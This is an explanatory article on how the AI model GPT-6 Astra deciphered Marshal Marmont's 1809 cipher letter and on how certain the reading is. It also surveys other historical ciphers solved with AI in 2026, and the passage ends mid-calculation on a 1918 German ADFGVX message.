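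The blurry scan also explains a bit of the delay. The News International emphasizes it, and a codebreaker with a bad transcription can waste weeks on a cipher he would otherwise have solved. But the signs were legible enough for a model to tell them apart, and a patient person could probably have done the same. He could also have checked the printed journal in a library, which is likely to be clearer than the scan.

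The remaining explanation is neglect, which is the one Church gives. He told AFP that historians "have more important problems to solve" and that many ciphers like this one therefore sit unattended. He titled the last part of his write-up "A problem nobody could afford". A historian would have needed good French, some skill at codebreaking and several free weeks to attempt it, without knowing whether the letter contained a war plan or a routine request for supplies. Scovell had a much better reason to persevere, because his general could use the deciphered messages against an army a few days' march away.

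Euronews, however, reported that several researchers had tried over the decades to reconstruct the letter's contents, and that none had published a full decipherment. If that is right, neglect alone doesn't explain why the letter stayed unread. But Euronews doesn't name these researchers, and the only attempt Church describes is Bourdeau's, from 2026. Tant's table might be a trace of an earlier attempt, though it looks more like a copy. Someone may also have tried and failed without telling anybody, since codebreakers don't usually publish their failures.

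The wrong year was probably a bigger obstacle than the blur. A codebreaker who knows roughly what a message is about can look for cribs, which are words or phrases he expects to find in the plaintext. Napoleon's order of 16 March, with its matching list of armies, was an excellent source of cribs for this letter. Anyone who had dated the letter to March 1809 could have found the order in the published correspondence and looked for Danzig and Rivoli in the cipher, but the correspondence for 1807 contained no matching order.

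## How did the AI model get from a blurred scan to readable French?

GPT-6 Astra turned the scan into a list of signs, read about a third of the marks with Daniel Tant's partial key, and ran a program that searched for the rest of the key. Codebreakers have used all these methods for decades, but here, unusually, one general-purpose model did the whole job in about six hours for a user who had never broken a cipher.

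### Choosing the letter

Church got the idea from Carter Leffen, another newcomer to codebreaking, who had used GPT-6 Astra to read a German Army Enigma message from July 1941. According to Church, the model worked on that message for about ten hours. Leffen's website about it, *MVUEH*, dates the work to 14 and 15 September 2026. Church dated his write-up 18 September but wrote in it that he had seen Leffen's post a week earlier, which would be before Leffen's work began, so either the week or the date is inexact. Church made his announcement on 30 September, about two weeks at most after he got the idea.

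To Church, the Marmont letter on Tomokiyo's list looked manageable because Marmont's 1811 code had been small. He also saw from Daniel Bourdeau's notes that Bourdeau had stopped before finishing, and wanted to see how far he could get himself.

### One prompt and one image

Live Science reports that Church gave the model one prompt and one image, the scan of the 1969 plate. GPT-6 Astra can work for hours on a single instruction without asking the user anything. It can enlarge part of a picture, write a program, run it, and change it based on the output. Church calls the six hours "model execution time".

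Some of the usual difficulties were resolved before the model started. *Segmenting Numerical Substitution Ciphers* (Aldarrab and May, 2022) lists detecting the cipher type and the plaintext language among the problems researchers have studied most. Here the first line showed that the language was French, and Tomokiyo's entry described the system. Tant's table also gives two signs for C, as one would expect in a homophonic cipher.

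Aldarrab and May study a harder problem, in which a clerk writes numbers of different lengths without gaps and a codebreaker can't tell where one sign ends and the next begins. The digits 352273 might be 35-22-73 or 3-52-27-3, and a wrong guess ruins everything after it. The numbers in the Marmont letter all have two digits, so this was much less of a problem.

### From a picture to a list of signs

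The plate has 24 rows of about 54 marks each, and the model had to label every mark. It cut the picture into rows and read them one at a time. This probably helped with the low resolution, because models that read images tend to miss small details in a large picture.

Nobody had a complete chart of the signs, so GPT-6 Astra could not look up each mark. It first gave every visibly different mark its own provisional name, even where two looked like variants of the same sign. This produced 175 names for 1,320 marks. It later compared the names and merged those that belonged to the same sign. The final count is 1,300 marks and 155 signs.

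In a homophonic cipher, treating one sign as two by mistake does less harm than treating two signs as one. If one sign for E ends up with two names, the solver may still match both to E, just as it would with two real homophones. The total of 155 could therefore be slightly too high without changing the French text.

The number of marks also fell, from 1,320 to 1,300, which merging names doesn't explain. Some of the 20 missing marks may have been blots, or strokes that turned out to be part of a neighboring symbol.

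The model also had to recognize that the clerk wrote CONSEQUENT in the fourteenth row in ordinary letters, not in cipher. Because the cipher uses some single letters as signs, a careless transcriber could have added C, O, N and the others to the list of signs and tried to work out their meanings.

A historian who reads old handwriting normally does this part of the work, or the codebreaker does it himself, as Tomokiyo did for the 1657 letter he posted in October 2025. Few people do either job for a living, and the *Proceedings of Histocrypt 2026* (2026), from a conference on historical ciphers, contain just 27 papers.

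### Why 1,300 marks are not many

The letter averages only about eight marks per sign, compared with 50 for a letter of the same length in a simple 26-sign cipher.

A sign expected to occur eight times will often occur five or eleven times by chance, so a codebreaker who finds one sign six times and another ten times learns almost nothing about which letters they stand for.

Counting pairs of letters, usually the next thing to try, works even less well. ES makes up about 3% of letter pairs in French, so a text of 1,300 letters should contain it about 40 times. In a simple cipher, with one sign per letter, the same two signs would appear side by side about 40 times, which is easy to notice. But if E and S have five signs each, ES can be written in 5 × 5 = 25 ways, and each appears only once or twice.

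Trying every key is impossible too. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 24 letters, there would be 24^155 possible keys, a number with 214 digits.

Still, people have solved ciphers with a similar ratio by hand. In 1969, the Zodiac killer sent Californian newspapers a cipher with 408 marks and 54 different signs, or between seven and eight marks per sign. A schoolteacher and his wife solved it within days. However, they had only about a third as many signs to identify as there are in the Marmont letter, and none of the whole-word signs that complicate that letter.

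### What the partial key was worth

Tant's table supplied values for 33 of the 155 signs, which account for 435 of the 1,300 marks, or about a third of the text. These were mostly the common signs, occurring 13 times each on average. The other 122 signs, which make up the remaining 865 marks, were harder to work out because they occurred only seven times each on average.

The table helped because the known letters are spread through the text. If a third of the letters are known and they fall at random, only about one in eight five-letter stretches has no known letter. Even with the table, trying every key was impossible, because 122 signs were still unknown and the number of possible keys had 169 digits.

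A crossword works much the same way. Suppose a codebreaker sees A?M?E in a military letter, where each question mark is a sign he can't yet read. *Armée* (army) is the obvious guess, and it gives him a sign for R and another for E. He can then fill in those letters wherever the signs occur, which may complete other words. Someone without any key also makes guesses, but he has nothing reliable to test them against, and early mistakes can lead to many more.

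### How the solver searched

The solver used simulated annealing, a general search method from the 1980s. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets the atoms in metal settle into a better arrangement.

A program of this kind starts with a trial key, which may be little more than random letters for the unknown signs. It deciphers the text with that key and scores how closely the result resembles French. Then it changes the key slightly, for example by reading one sign as O instead of A, and scores the text again. It repeats this a great many times.

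The score is based on how often short runs of letters occur in French, where QUE and ENT are common and QXE hardly ever appears. Church writes that the solver used runs of three, four and five letters, with statistics from Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont's memoirs. Hugo and Dumas wrote a generation or more after 1809, but this matters little for letter patterns. The memoirs were a sensible addition because they are full of the ranks, place names and troop movements that a letter to Marmont was likely to mention.

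In the usual form of such a score, *p* is the frequency of each run in ordinary French and the program adds up the logarithms:

score = log *p*(first run) + log *p*(second run) + …

One very rare run lowers the total sharply. The program doesn't have to recognize words, because text made of common runs usually contains them.

A program that keeps a change only if it raises the score gets stuck. Suppose two signs stand for QU, but the current key has them as LE. Changing L to Q gives QE, which is almost unknown in French, so the score falls and the program undoes the change. Changing E to U first gives LU, which is rarer than LE, so the program probably undoes that too. To reach QU, it would have to keep one of these changes long enough to make the other.

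Simulated annealing solves this by sometimes keeping a change for the worse. If the change lowers the score by *d*, the program keeps it with probability

e^(−*d*/*T*)

where *T* is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. Early on, the program accepts many bad changes and roams widely among the keys. Towards the end it accepts almost none, and settles on the best key nearby. The known values help here too. If Tant's table had already fixed the second sign as U, the program would only have to find the Q, and that change would raise the score at once.

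Codebreakers who work on such ciphers today usually do this step with a program too, either ready-made or their own. According to The News International, GPT-6 Astra used its own. Simulated annealing is a textbook method, so the work was competent but not new.

### The signs that stood for words

A solver that gives each sign one letter will fail on a sign that means *vous* or *général*, because any letter it tries will produce incorrect French in most places where the sign appears. GPT-6 Astra looked for signs that repeatedly caused errors in otherwise good French and tested them as whole words. Twenty-nine turned out to be words, and two more stood for a double S.

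This leaves about 91 signs whose single-letter values the model had to find, on top of the 33 from Tant's table. The 29 words may have been harder, because a letter sign has only about two dozen possible values, while a word sign could stand for any word the two correspondents used often. Tant's table may have helped a little with the words too, if the model had the ARCSI sheet, because that sheet lists common words, though without their signs.

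It is easy to mistake a plausible reading for the correct one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a line reads JE?AIECRIT, where the question mark is one unknown sign. If the sign stands for the letter L, the line reads *je l'ai écrit* (I wrote it). If it stands for the word *vous*, the line reads *je vous ai écrit* (I wrote to you). Both are good French, so either could be right. But if the same sign appears later in QUE?AVEZRECU, *vous* gives *que vous avez reçu* (that you have received), while L gives nonsense.

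The model followed the same logic when deciding whether to accept a new value for a sign. A value that improved the French in one place also had to work everywhere else the sign occurred, and the model rechecked those marks in the scan. Sometimes a value that works in six places and fails in a seventh is right, and the seventh mark has been misread. A codebreaker working from someone else's transcription can't easily catch this, since he may never look at the original. Here the same model had transcribed and deciphered the letter, and it could still check its readings against the scan.

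The rule doesn't help with a sign that occurs only once. The News International reports that five signs remain ambiguous for this reason. Context can often settle the value of such a sign, as it would if only the last letter of *général* were missing, but sometimes two or three values fit equally well. The five signs make up five of the letter's 1,300 marks, or 0.4%. A doubtful letter is harmless in a common word but may matter in a name or a number.

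### What Church did himself

Church chose the letter, wrote the prompt and supplied the picture. The picture was an important contribution because the lack of one had stopped Bourdeau.

"I didn't believe it at first", Church told Live Science. After the run, he spent some evenings going over the result and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it.

Church says the model cut up the picture, read and sorted the signs, and broke the cipher. He also describes the checks that followed, but doesn't say who made them. Some may have taken place during the six hours and others during his evenings.

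It's also unclear who found Tant's table. The News International says that the model linked it to the letter and that nobody had done so before. Church only calls it a table for this cipher, and names it and the plate as the two files where the work began. If the model found the table in a web search, it made a connection that the wrong name "Grammont" had made harder for everyone else. If Church put a link to it in the prompt, he deserves the credit for that, and the model started with more than one image. The phrase "one prompt and one image" fits either version.

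The difference matters for judging what the model can do alone, because searching for a key is much easier when a third of the text is already readable than when starting from nothing. Knowing that a partial key exists also helps a great deal.

### How much did Church need to know?

Church told AFP, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking and that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". A commenter on *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI* (2026), a short post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted a similar remark from Church's write-up: "A patient specialist could have done this in 1970".

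That is probably true. A specialist in 1970 didn't have simulated annealing, but he could have guessed words and tested them by hand, as codebreakers had done for centuries.

The comparison understates the model's contribution, though. A patient beginner in 1970 could have listed the signs but not deciphered them. He would not have known what a homophonic cipher was or how to look for signs that stand for words, and he might not have known enough French to recognize a good result. Church didn't need to know these things because GPT-6 Astra could already apply the methods and read French.

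"Very little" also refers only to codebreaking and history. Church is an AI engineer, so he presumably knew how to give a model a long task and tell when its output needed checking. Someone without that experience might have accepted a worse answer or given up on a good one.

### The released files

Church published his solution as a package that anyone can download. According to The News International, it contains transcriptions, decipherment tables and scripts. A reader can pick any mark on the plate, see which sign the transcription gives for it, look up that sign in the table and follow it through the rest of the letter. The press articles don't allow this because they mostly quote a few lines of the French or a translation.

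The package includes a script that regenerates the decoded text from the transcription and the key. This is much easier than finding the key, because the program only has to look up one sign after another, as Marmont's own clerk would have done. If the script prints the text Church published, then that text follows from his transcription and his key. The result doesn't show how many attempts the model needed.

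Neither The News International nor The Straits Times gives the wording of the prompt, the cost of the six hours or the number of failed runs, if there were any. Church also mentions no mistakes in describing the transcription and the search, although a search of this kind rarely succeeds the first time. The number of failed runs matters because a model that succeeds only once in ten attempts is less dependable than one that succeeds on the first, and its user must be able to recognize the nine failures.

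The simplest way to find out would be to give GPT-6 Astra the same picture several more times. But the solution is now online, so the model would have to work without web access. Later models may also have seen the answer in their training data.

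## How certain is the reading?

The key as a whole is almost certainly right. The letter has 1,300 marks, several times the length at which a wrong key could still produce sensible French, and the decoded text agrees with Napoleon's order of 16 March 1809. The reading of individual characters is less certain, especially in names, and none of the press accounts mentions a historian who has checked the French against the scan.

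Some doubt was reasonable at first. The Swiss article *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (Netzwoche, 2026) says the recent AI decipherments raise questions about the reliability of their results. A language model can write fluent French about Napoleon's marshals without having broken a cipher, so the decoded text has to be derivable from the ciphertext.

### Church's argument

Church told Live Science that his solution is "mechanically testable", with "essentially zero chance" that an incorrect key could give coherent and historically consistent text. Anyone can check this without trusting the model, by applying the key to the marks and seeing whether French comes out. If GPT-6 Astra had made up the letter, it would have had no consistent key, because the same sign would have needed different meanings in different rows.

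Church's script would run the same way with a wrong key, so running it doesn't show that the reading is correct. How certain the reading is depends on whether a wrong key could produce text this good.

A short cipher message can easily have more than one possible reading. A message of five different signs could be *Paris* or *Milan*, or even *armée*, because in a homophonic cipher the two Es may have different signs. Nothing in the message favours one of these over the others. In a longer message the signs start to recur, and each must stand for the same letter every time. Most keys then produce nonsense somewhere, and eventually only one is left.

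### How long is long enough?

The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s roughly when that happens. He called the length at which only one key should still give sensible text the "unicity distance":

unicity distance = *H* / *D*

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the key and *D* is the redundancy of the language per letter, both in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one letter out of 24 takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

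Redundancy is the part of a text that a reader could have predicted. In French, U nearly always follows Q, so the U in *que* adds almost no information. This predictability exposes a wrong key, because a wrong key will soon put something other than a U after a Q.

If each of the 155 signs in the Marmont letter can stand for any of 24 letters, then

*H* = 155 × log₂ 24 ≈ 711 bits

With a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter, the unicity distance is 711 / 3.2, or about 220 letters. The Marmont letter has nearly six times as many marks.

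The same reasoning gives a rough count of the wrong keys that would still produce sensible text from *n* letters:

2^(711 − 3.2*n*)

For the first 100 letters, the expected number has 118 digits, so a codebreaker with only two rows of the letter could read almost any message into them. By 300 letters the number is far below one, and at 1,300 it is negligible.

The 3.2 bits is the usual textbook figure for English, not French. An alphabet of 26 letters can carry up to 4.7 bits per letter, but English carries only about 1.5, which leaves 3.2. French is probably similar, but an old letter may be less predictable than a printed book. In a 2025 conference paper, *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, the scholar Benedek Láng points out that early scribes spelled inconsistently and made mistakes. They also differed over accents and over whether to treat U and V as separate letters.

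The estimate has a wide margin for this. A text of 1,300 letters would be too short only if the redundancy fell below 0.55 bits per letter. The unequal frequencies of French letters alone supply about that much, and the patterns in how letters follow one another add more.

### Words, blanks and extra signs

The simple estimate also assumes that every sign stands for a letter, but at least 29 stand for whole words. If each of those could be any of 10,000 French words, identifying it would take 13.3 bits instead of the 4.6 for a letter, which adds about 250 bits in total. The codebreaker also doesn't know in advance which 29 signs stand for words, and that adds roughly another 100 bits.

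This table gives the unicity distance under different assumptions, with the textbook redundancy and with a much lower one.

| Assumption about the signs | Uncertainty about the key | Letters needed at 3.2 bits | Letters needed at 1.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 signs, all letters | 711 bits | 220 | 470 |
| 175 signs, all letters | 802 bits | 250 | 530 |
| 155 signs, 29 of them words | 1,070 bits | 330 | 710 |

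The second row applies if GPT-6 Astra was wrong to merge its 175 provisional signs into 155. The third row is the most realistic. Word signs take up some of the 1,300 marks, about 240 if they are as common as the average sign. Even if they take up 480, about 800 marks are left for letters, which is still enough in every row.

Some signs may also be nulls, which mean nothing. Antipov (2026), in *Историки ждали больше двух веков. GPT-6 Astra за 6 часов расшифровала письмо*, says the clerk included a few to confuse codebreakers. Nulls hardly change the arithmetic, because they only add a twenty-fifth possible value for each sign. But a codebreaker may be tempted to cheat by dismissing awkward signs as nulls. To prevent this, a sign read as a null in one place must be read as a null everywhere.

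All these figures are rough, but they show that Church's "essentially zero" fairly describes the whole key, and that the conclusion doesn't depend on a lucky choice of numbers. By contrast, the Cyphral Distich has only 64 numbers. Jaff's *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (2026) reported that cipher solved in August. A commenter on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) wondered whether more specialists in historical ciphers would weigh in.

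### Single signs, names and numbers

A key can be wrong for one sign and right for all the others. Shannon's estimate doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a wrong key turns the letter into random text. If a sign occurs only once and the key has it as L instead of T, the other 1,299 marks come out the same, so good French in the rest of the letter can't reveal the mistake.

By the same arithmetic, choosing among 24 letters takes 4.6 bits, and each occurrence of a sign in a readable passage supplies very roughly 3.2. One occurrence is therefore often too few to establish a sign's value, but two or three are usually enough. This fits Church's list of doubtful signs, which The News International says are the five that occur only once. Antipov says other readings of these signs could change a few words but not the general meaning.

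The estimate does not account for marks misread during transcription. Names are especially vulnerable to these errors, because the letter patterns of French are a poor guide to the spelling of Klagenfurt or Donauwörth. A reader can check those two on a map, but an error in the name of a village or a junior officer might go unnoticed.

Errors in numbers can be harder to spot. In French, one wrong letter turns *six mille* (6,000) into *dix mille* (10,000), and both make sense. The troop strengths in this letter are less prone to such errors, at least if the clerk spelled them out, because they are all large round numbers, and *quarante* (forty) and *soixante* (sixty) differ in several letters. Napoleon's order also gives similar figures.

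Having one model do both the transcription and the codebreaking creates a further difficulty. Rechecking the scan when the decoded French looks wrong is good practice, and it probably corrected real mistakes. But on a scan this blurred, someone who expects an 8 may see one where the clerk wrote a 3, which can make the decoded text read more smoothly than the evidence justifies.

The danger is limited, because only signs that look alike can be confused. Church also writes that the model sorted its 175 provisional signs before it began breaking the cipher, so no decoded French could have influenced it at that stage. A second transcription, by someone who hadn't seen the solution, would show how many marks are in doubt.

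### Where the letter fits in Láng's classification

Láng's paper sorts ciphers and codes by how far anyone can confirm a claimed solution. He wrote it to help people judge the sensational codebreaking stories that appear in the press every week.

Solutions to simple ciphers are the easiest to verify, because once someone publishes a key, anyone can check whether it works on another part of the text. The hardest to verify are solutions to invented languages, in which signs stand for whole ideas and the grammar is unknown. Láng imagines a codebreaker who claims that such a text is a series of nouns in no grammatical order. Nobody could refute him, but someone else could read the same text as a list of demons.

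Solutions to homophonic ciphers are relatively safe. Láng thinks Shannon's formula can show objectively whether a solution is well founded, provided the text is long enough. His example of a poorly founded solution is an early attempt at the Zodiac killer's second long cipher. A historian of cryptography proposed a reading of the first half, about 170 marks, that by Láng's account needed nearly 100 signs, or fewer than two marks per sign. Other specialists rejected the reading. In 2020, David Oranchak and two colleagues announced a solution to the whole message, and specialists accepted it within about a day. The Marmont letter has more than eight marks per sign.

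It also matters that Church's reading has to account for all 24 rows, because a method that uses a few letters and ignores the rest can find almost anything. Láng discusses the "Bible code", a theory that evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew Bible spell out predictions. When its best-known promoter, the journalist Michael Drosnin, challenged his critics to find assassinations in *Moby Dick*, they promptly found Trotsky, Gandhi and Kennedy.

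The readings of the 29 word signs are less certain than those of the letters. Láng says that confirming a code resembles a "hermeneutic circle". The codebreaker guesses a word from the context, then checks the guess against the rest of the message and the history. Common words such as *de* and *que* are easy to confirm because they occur so often, but rarer words may be harder. If a sign could mean either *troupes* (troops) or *forces*, both may fit every sentence it appears in, and counting letters cannot show which is right.

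The sheet on the ARCSI website lists 29 words and phrases. If they are the same 29 that the model found, and it found them without using the list, that would be very good evidence for the word values. If the model did have the list, it had only 29 candidates for each word sign instead of thousands, so a wrong guess was less likely.

Láng doesn't expect anyone to solve a code completely, because one or two signs usually remain unsolved. By that standard, a letter with five doubtful marks has been deciphered well.

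### Does the history agree?

DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) reports that the letter's list of armies matches Napoleon's order to Eugène almost item by item. This is the best evidence for the reading from outside the letter, because a wrong key could not have produced such a match by accident.

The match would be weaker evidence if the model had used the order to guess the letter's wording. Church's description of the search mentions Tant's values, the one plain word in row 14 and a collection of French texts, but not the order. The order may still have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data, since it has been in print since the nineteenth century. That could have influenced the model's choice between two plausible words. It is very unlikely to have produced the whole list, because the reading of each sign must also make sense in the rest of the letter.

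The differences between the two documents also support the reading. The printed order breaks off before Napoleon's insult, while the deciphered letter has a complete and differently worded one, so the model could not have copied the insult from the order.

Other details fit the events of 1809. Antipov notes that the Austrian positions in the letter match the directions from which Austria attacked in April. He also has a good explanation for the false statement that the Russians were marching. A few days before the letter was sent, Napoleon had given instructions to spread the idea that Russia would soon move, although he didn't yet know whether it would. Eugène was repeating what Napoleon wanted people to believe. Someone inventing the letter from a history of the war would probably not have made this mistake.

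The date is a weaker check. The opening line, which is not in cipher, mentions a letter of the 20th. That fits the late-March date of the deciphered part, but many other combinations of dates would have fitted too. Finding one of the three earlier letters would be more convincing, especially if it was in the same cipher, because reading a second letter with the key from the first is about the best test of a decipherment.

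### Checks that are less independent than they look

The model took the 33 values in Tant's partial key as given, so the finished key's agreement with them isn't a separate check. But those values cover 435 marks throughout the letter, and a table for some other cipher would have put wrong letters into most of the words. The good French that formed around them shows that Tant's table belongs to this letter. To check the model against the table, someone would have to run the search without it and see whether the same values came out.

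The solver had evaluated its results partly against Marmont's own memoirs, which Antipov says might raise the suspicion that it was fitting the letter to familiar texts. Church therefore removed the memoirs and the other texts from Napoleon's time and ran the search again. Antipov says the solver recovered the same reading, while DeepTech says only that it recovered the same main content.

This is useful evidence that the French didn't come from the memoirs. But the test was Church's own and used the same model's transcription and program, so it would not reveal a transcription error.

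### Who else has checked it?

Satoshi Tomokiyo's review is the only outside check that the press reports describe. DeepTech, citing Church, says that Tomokiyo examined the solution, marked the entry on Cryptiana as solved and corrected the year from 1807 to 1809.

The review and the "solved" label count as one piece of evidence, since Tomokiyo was responsible for both. It is still good evidence, because he knows these ciphers well, he had no part in the solution, and a false entry would damage a list that other codebreakers rely on. But the reports don't describe how he checked the solution. He may have compared hundreds of marks with the scan, or only tried the key on a few rows and read the French. Checking a few rows would be enough to confirm the key but would miss most errors in single letters.

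None of these reports names a historian or a journal that has examined the full text. Live Science asked a historian for an opinion, but that is not the same as a line-by-line check. The discovery was announced about two months ago, and journals normally take longer than that to review and publish an article.

A codebreaker could add little to the case for the key, but a historian who knows Eugène's correspondence could help more with the text by checking the names and spotting any phrase a French officer of 1809 wouldn't have used. The original letter, if it still exists, would also make it possible to read many of the marks that are too blurred on the 1969 plate.

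## Which other old ciphers were solved with AI in 2026?

AI models solved dozens of other old ciphers in 2026, but only a few of the solutions have published details. The best documented are two poems that the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart turned into numbers in the 1650s, a German radio message from 1918 and two German Enigma messages from 1941. Many of the others come from Satoshi Tomokiyo's list.

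| Cipher | Date | Length | Model | Running time | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyphral Distich | 1653 | 64 numbers | Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 minutes | David Oranchak |
| Cyphral Octastich | 1652 | 285 numbers | Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | Oranchak, and a partial check against a 1652 copy |
| ADFGVX radio message | 27 November 1918 | 170 letters | GPT-6 Astra | not given | no named specialist |
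| Enigma message MVUEH | 10 July 1941 | 82 letters | GPT-6 Astra | about ten hours | Frode Weierud |
| Enigma message FMNGI | 31 July 1941 | 63 letters | Claude Opus 5 | not given | reported by Weierud |

### Urquhart's two lines of numbers

Urquhart, a royalist best known for translating Rabelais into English, published *Logopandecteision*, a plan for a universal language, in 1653. The Cyphral Distich appears at the end of at least some copies. A distich is a pair of verse lines, and this one has two lines of 32 numbers, none higher than 70. A contributor to the journal *Notes and Queries* posed it as an open problem in 1899, and Klaus Schmeh, a German writer on historical ciphers, later put it on his list of the 50 most important unsolved ones.

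Jaff, of the AI testing company Vals AI, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to find an unsolved cipher and solve it. Jaff ruled out ciphers that could support many plausible answers, along with the hardest and most famous ones, and told the model to look up its own successes in mathematics as encouragement. The model looked through various candidates, chose the Distich and solved it in 44 minutes without further help. Other leading models had produced no verified solution in several months of similar attempts.

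The numbers refer to words in the book itself, though people had tried to find out which letter each number stands for. The book has 32 numbered petitions just before the cipher, which Urquhart called "Proquiritations", and each line of the cipher has 32 numbers. The first number in a line refers to the first petition, the second number to the second petition, and so on. Each number gives the position of a word in its petition, and the first letter of that word is a letter of the message.

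The first line begins 5, 3, 27, so the reader takes the fifth word of the first petition, the third word of the second and the twenty-seventh word of the third. These words begin with O, G and O, and the whole line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and". The second line starts again at the first petition and reads "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

Counting the numbers was useless because the same number could stand for different letters. The number 5 occurs seven times in the cipher. It stands for O twice, and for N, S, M, T and H once each.

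Urquhart left hints. He drew attention to the number 32 in the book, and the poem that goes with the cipher promises an honest reader "his own heart's wishes". Many of the petitions end with a phrase about a wish or a desire. A reader who had a copy of the book and connected these hints could have solved the Distich by hand at any time since 1653.

### The longer poem

Urquhart had published a longer cipher of the same kind a year earlier, in a book known as *The Jewel*. This cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, has eight lines and a short ending that he called the Decagram, and contains 285 numbers in total. Claude Fable 5.1 found that it uses the book's pages in place of petitions. The first number gives a word on page 1, the second a word on page 2, and so on to the end.

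The solution is a rhymed prayer that begins "Great Lord, mantaine that regal familie". It asks for Charles II to rule over the English, Scots and Irish, and ends by wishing him to be "our emperour, king, monarch and protector". England was a republic in 1652, so this would have been dangerous to print in plain English.

Nine letters in the fifth line, CONERTHTO, still make no sense. The reader expects a verb there, saying what should happen to "this usurp'd authoritie". The model tried several explanations, such as misprinted numbers and skipped pages, but none produced English. One commenter on Schneier's blog has suggested that "Conerth" is a family name. That seems unlikely, because the sentence would then have no obvious meaning.

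From the 159th number on, each number refers to the page before the one the rule predicts, as if Urquhart had used one page twice. An unexplained exception like this would normally count against a solution, but the book has 284 numbered pages and the cipher has 285 numbers, so using one page twice makes the last number refer to the last page.

### Are the solutions right?

At 64 letters, the Distich is too short to solve the way the Marmont letter was solved, where the codebreaker had to find the values of 155 signs. But the key to the Distich is a printed text, so only the rule for using it was unknown. If the model could have tried a million rules, choosing one would take about 20 bits, and at 3.2 bits per letter, about six letters of sensible English would be enough to identify the right one. If the solver may also miscount by one word in either direction at every number, it would take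 about 13 letters. By Jaff's account, only one of the Distich's 64 letters depends on a doubtful count, which requires treating the Latin phrase *hinc inde* as one word instead of two.

The numbers provide another check. Urquhart usually seems to have counted to the first word that began with the letter he needed, so common first letters should have low numbers and rare ones should often have high numbers. The three Ts in the Distich are 1, 1 and 5, while the K of "King" is 70, the highest number in the cipher. The K of "make" is only 13, but a single petition may easily have a K near the beginning.

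The model had more freedom with the Octastich. Of its 275 readable letters, 231 are exactly where the rule puts them, each taken from the first suitable word on the page. The other 44 are one to three words off. The explanation in the model's output is hyphens, ampersands and similar problems in the electronic text it used. A solver who could shift every number by up to three words either way would have seven words to choose from each time and could make almost anything fit, but this isn't a serious worry when 84% of the letters are exact.

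Doubts arose soon after Schneier mentioned the Distich on his blog on 9 September. The first commenter linked to a file from a group called Reticuli Labs, dated 1 September and labelled as a refutation, but wasn't sure what to make of it. Another quoted an unsourced statement then on Wikipedia that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book doesn't contain the cipher. Claude Fable 5.1 had worked from an 1834 edition. A third commenter pointed out that the original predates English copyright law, so there might be pirated copies with additions by somebody else. On 14 September Schneier added a note to his post saying he wasn't sure the result was correct.

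In the most useful reply, a commenter called kjfriedo wrote in comments on Schneier on Security (2026) that the rule does reproduce the message from the 1834 text. The British Library copy lacks the cipher, but according to records, a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland has it. If so, the copies differ, as copies of seventeenth-century books often do.

kjfriedo also obtained scans of a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow and checked the most difficult part of the Octastich against them. The unreadable letters came out as CONERTHTO again, so they aren't a fault in the electronic text. The page numbers in this copy run on without a gap or a repeat, which means that a printer's error in numbering can't explain the jump at the 159th number. The scans support the jump itself, although the first letter after it depends on how one counts a word split between two lines. In September kjfriedo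 had yet to check all 285 numbers.

David Oranchak, who helped solve the Zodiac killer's second long cipher, went through both solutions in a video in November and found that they appear to be correct. He also asked where the ciphers had first appeared, because he had traced the Distich back only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to a 1983 edition. If kjfriedo is right about the copies in Edinburgh and Glasgow, they show where the ciphers first appeared.

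It is still not certain who wrote the Distich or when. Anyone can check the rule by counting words in the 1834 edition, so it works whatever the British Library's copy contains. But if the cipher first appeared in 1834, it would be less than 200 years old and Urquhart would not have written it. That is unlikely, because a royalist had good reason to hide a prayer for Charles II in 1653 but an editor in 1834 did not. The Octastich, which uses the same method, also seems to have been part of the Glasgow copy from the start. A photograph of the last page of the Edinburgh copy would probably settle the question.

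### A German radio message from 1918

Schmeh's list of 50 also includes a set of German radio messages from the First World War. On 17 September, prinz (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had deciphered one of them, sent on 27 November 1918. Prinz is a pseudonym, used by someone whom Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) describes as a developer.

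The Germans introduced this type of cipher, called ADFGVX, in 1918. It is named after the only six letters that appear in an enciphered message. The Germans chose these letters because they are easy to tell apart in Morse code (Williams, 2026, *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally*). To encipher a message, the clerk first looks up each letter in a six-by-six grid, which has room for the alphabet and the ten digits. The grid's rows and columns are labeled A, D, F, G, V and X, so every letter becomes a pair, such as AV for E. The clerk then writes the pairs in rows under a keyword, rearranges the columns so that the keyword's letters are in alphabetical order, and sends the text column by column.

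The second step makes the cipher much stronger because it separates the two halves of each pair. A codebreaker can't count how often a pair such as AV occurs, since the A and the V may be dozens of letters apart. The French codebreaker Georges Painvin broke the system in 1918, reportedly working on it until he became ill. Later codebreakers, including George Lasry, have read hundreds of the messages, but prinz writes that more than a dozen had remained unsolved.

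GPT-6 Astra deciphered this message with TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG (troop movement), a keyword historians already knew from a book on German ciphers by J. Rives Childs. According to the book, the Germans began using this key on 9 December 1918, twelve days after the date of the message. The model's output included this mismatch as a possible reason nobody had solved the message, which makes sense if earlier codebreakers tried only the keys that were supposed to be in force that day. Nobody knows why the Germans used the key early.

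The message has 170 letters and the keyword has 19, so the clerk filled eight full rows and a ninth row of 18. Every column therefore has nine letters except the last one, under the keyword's final G, which has eight.

The keyword starts with T, which is sixteenth when its letters are in alphabetical order. Fifteen columns went out before the T column, including the short one, so the number of letters before it is

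14 × 9 + 8 = 134

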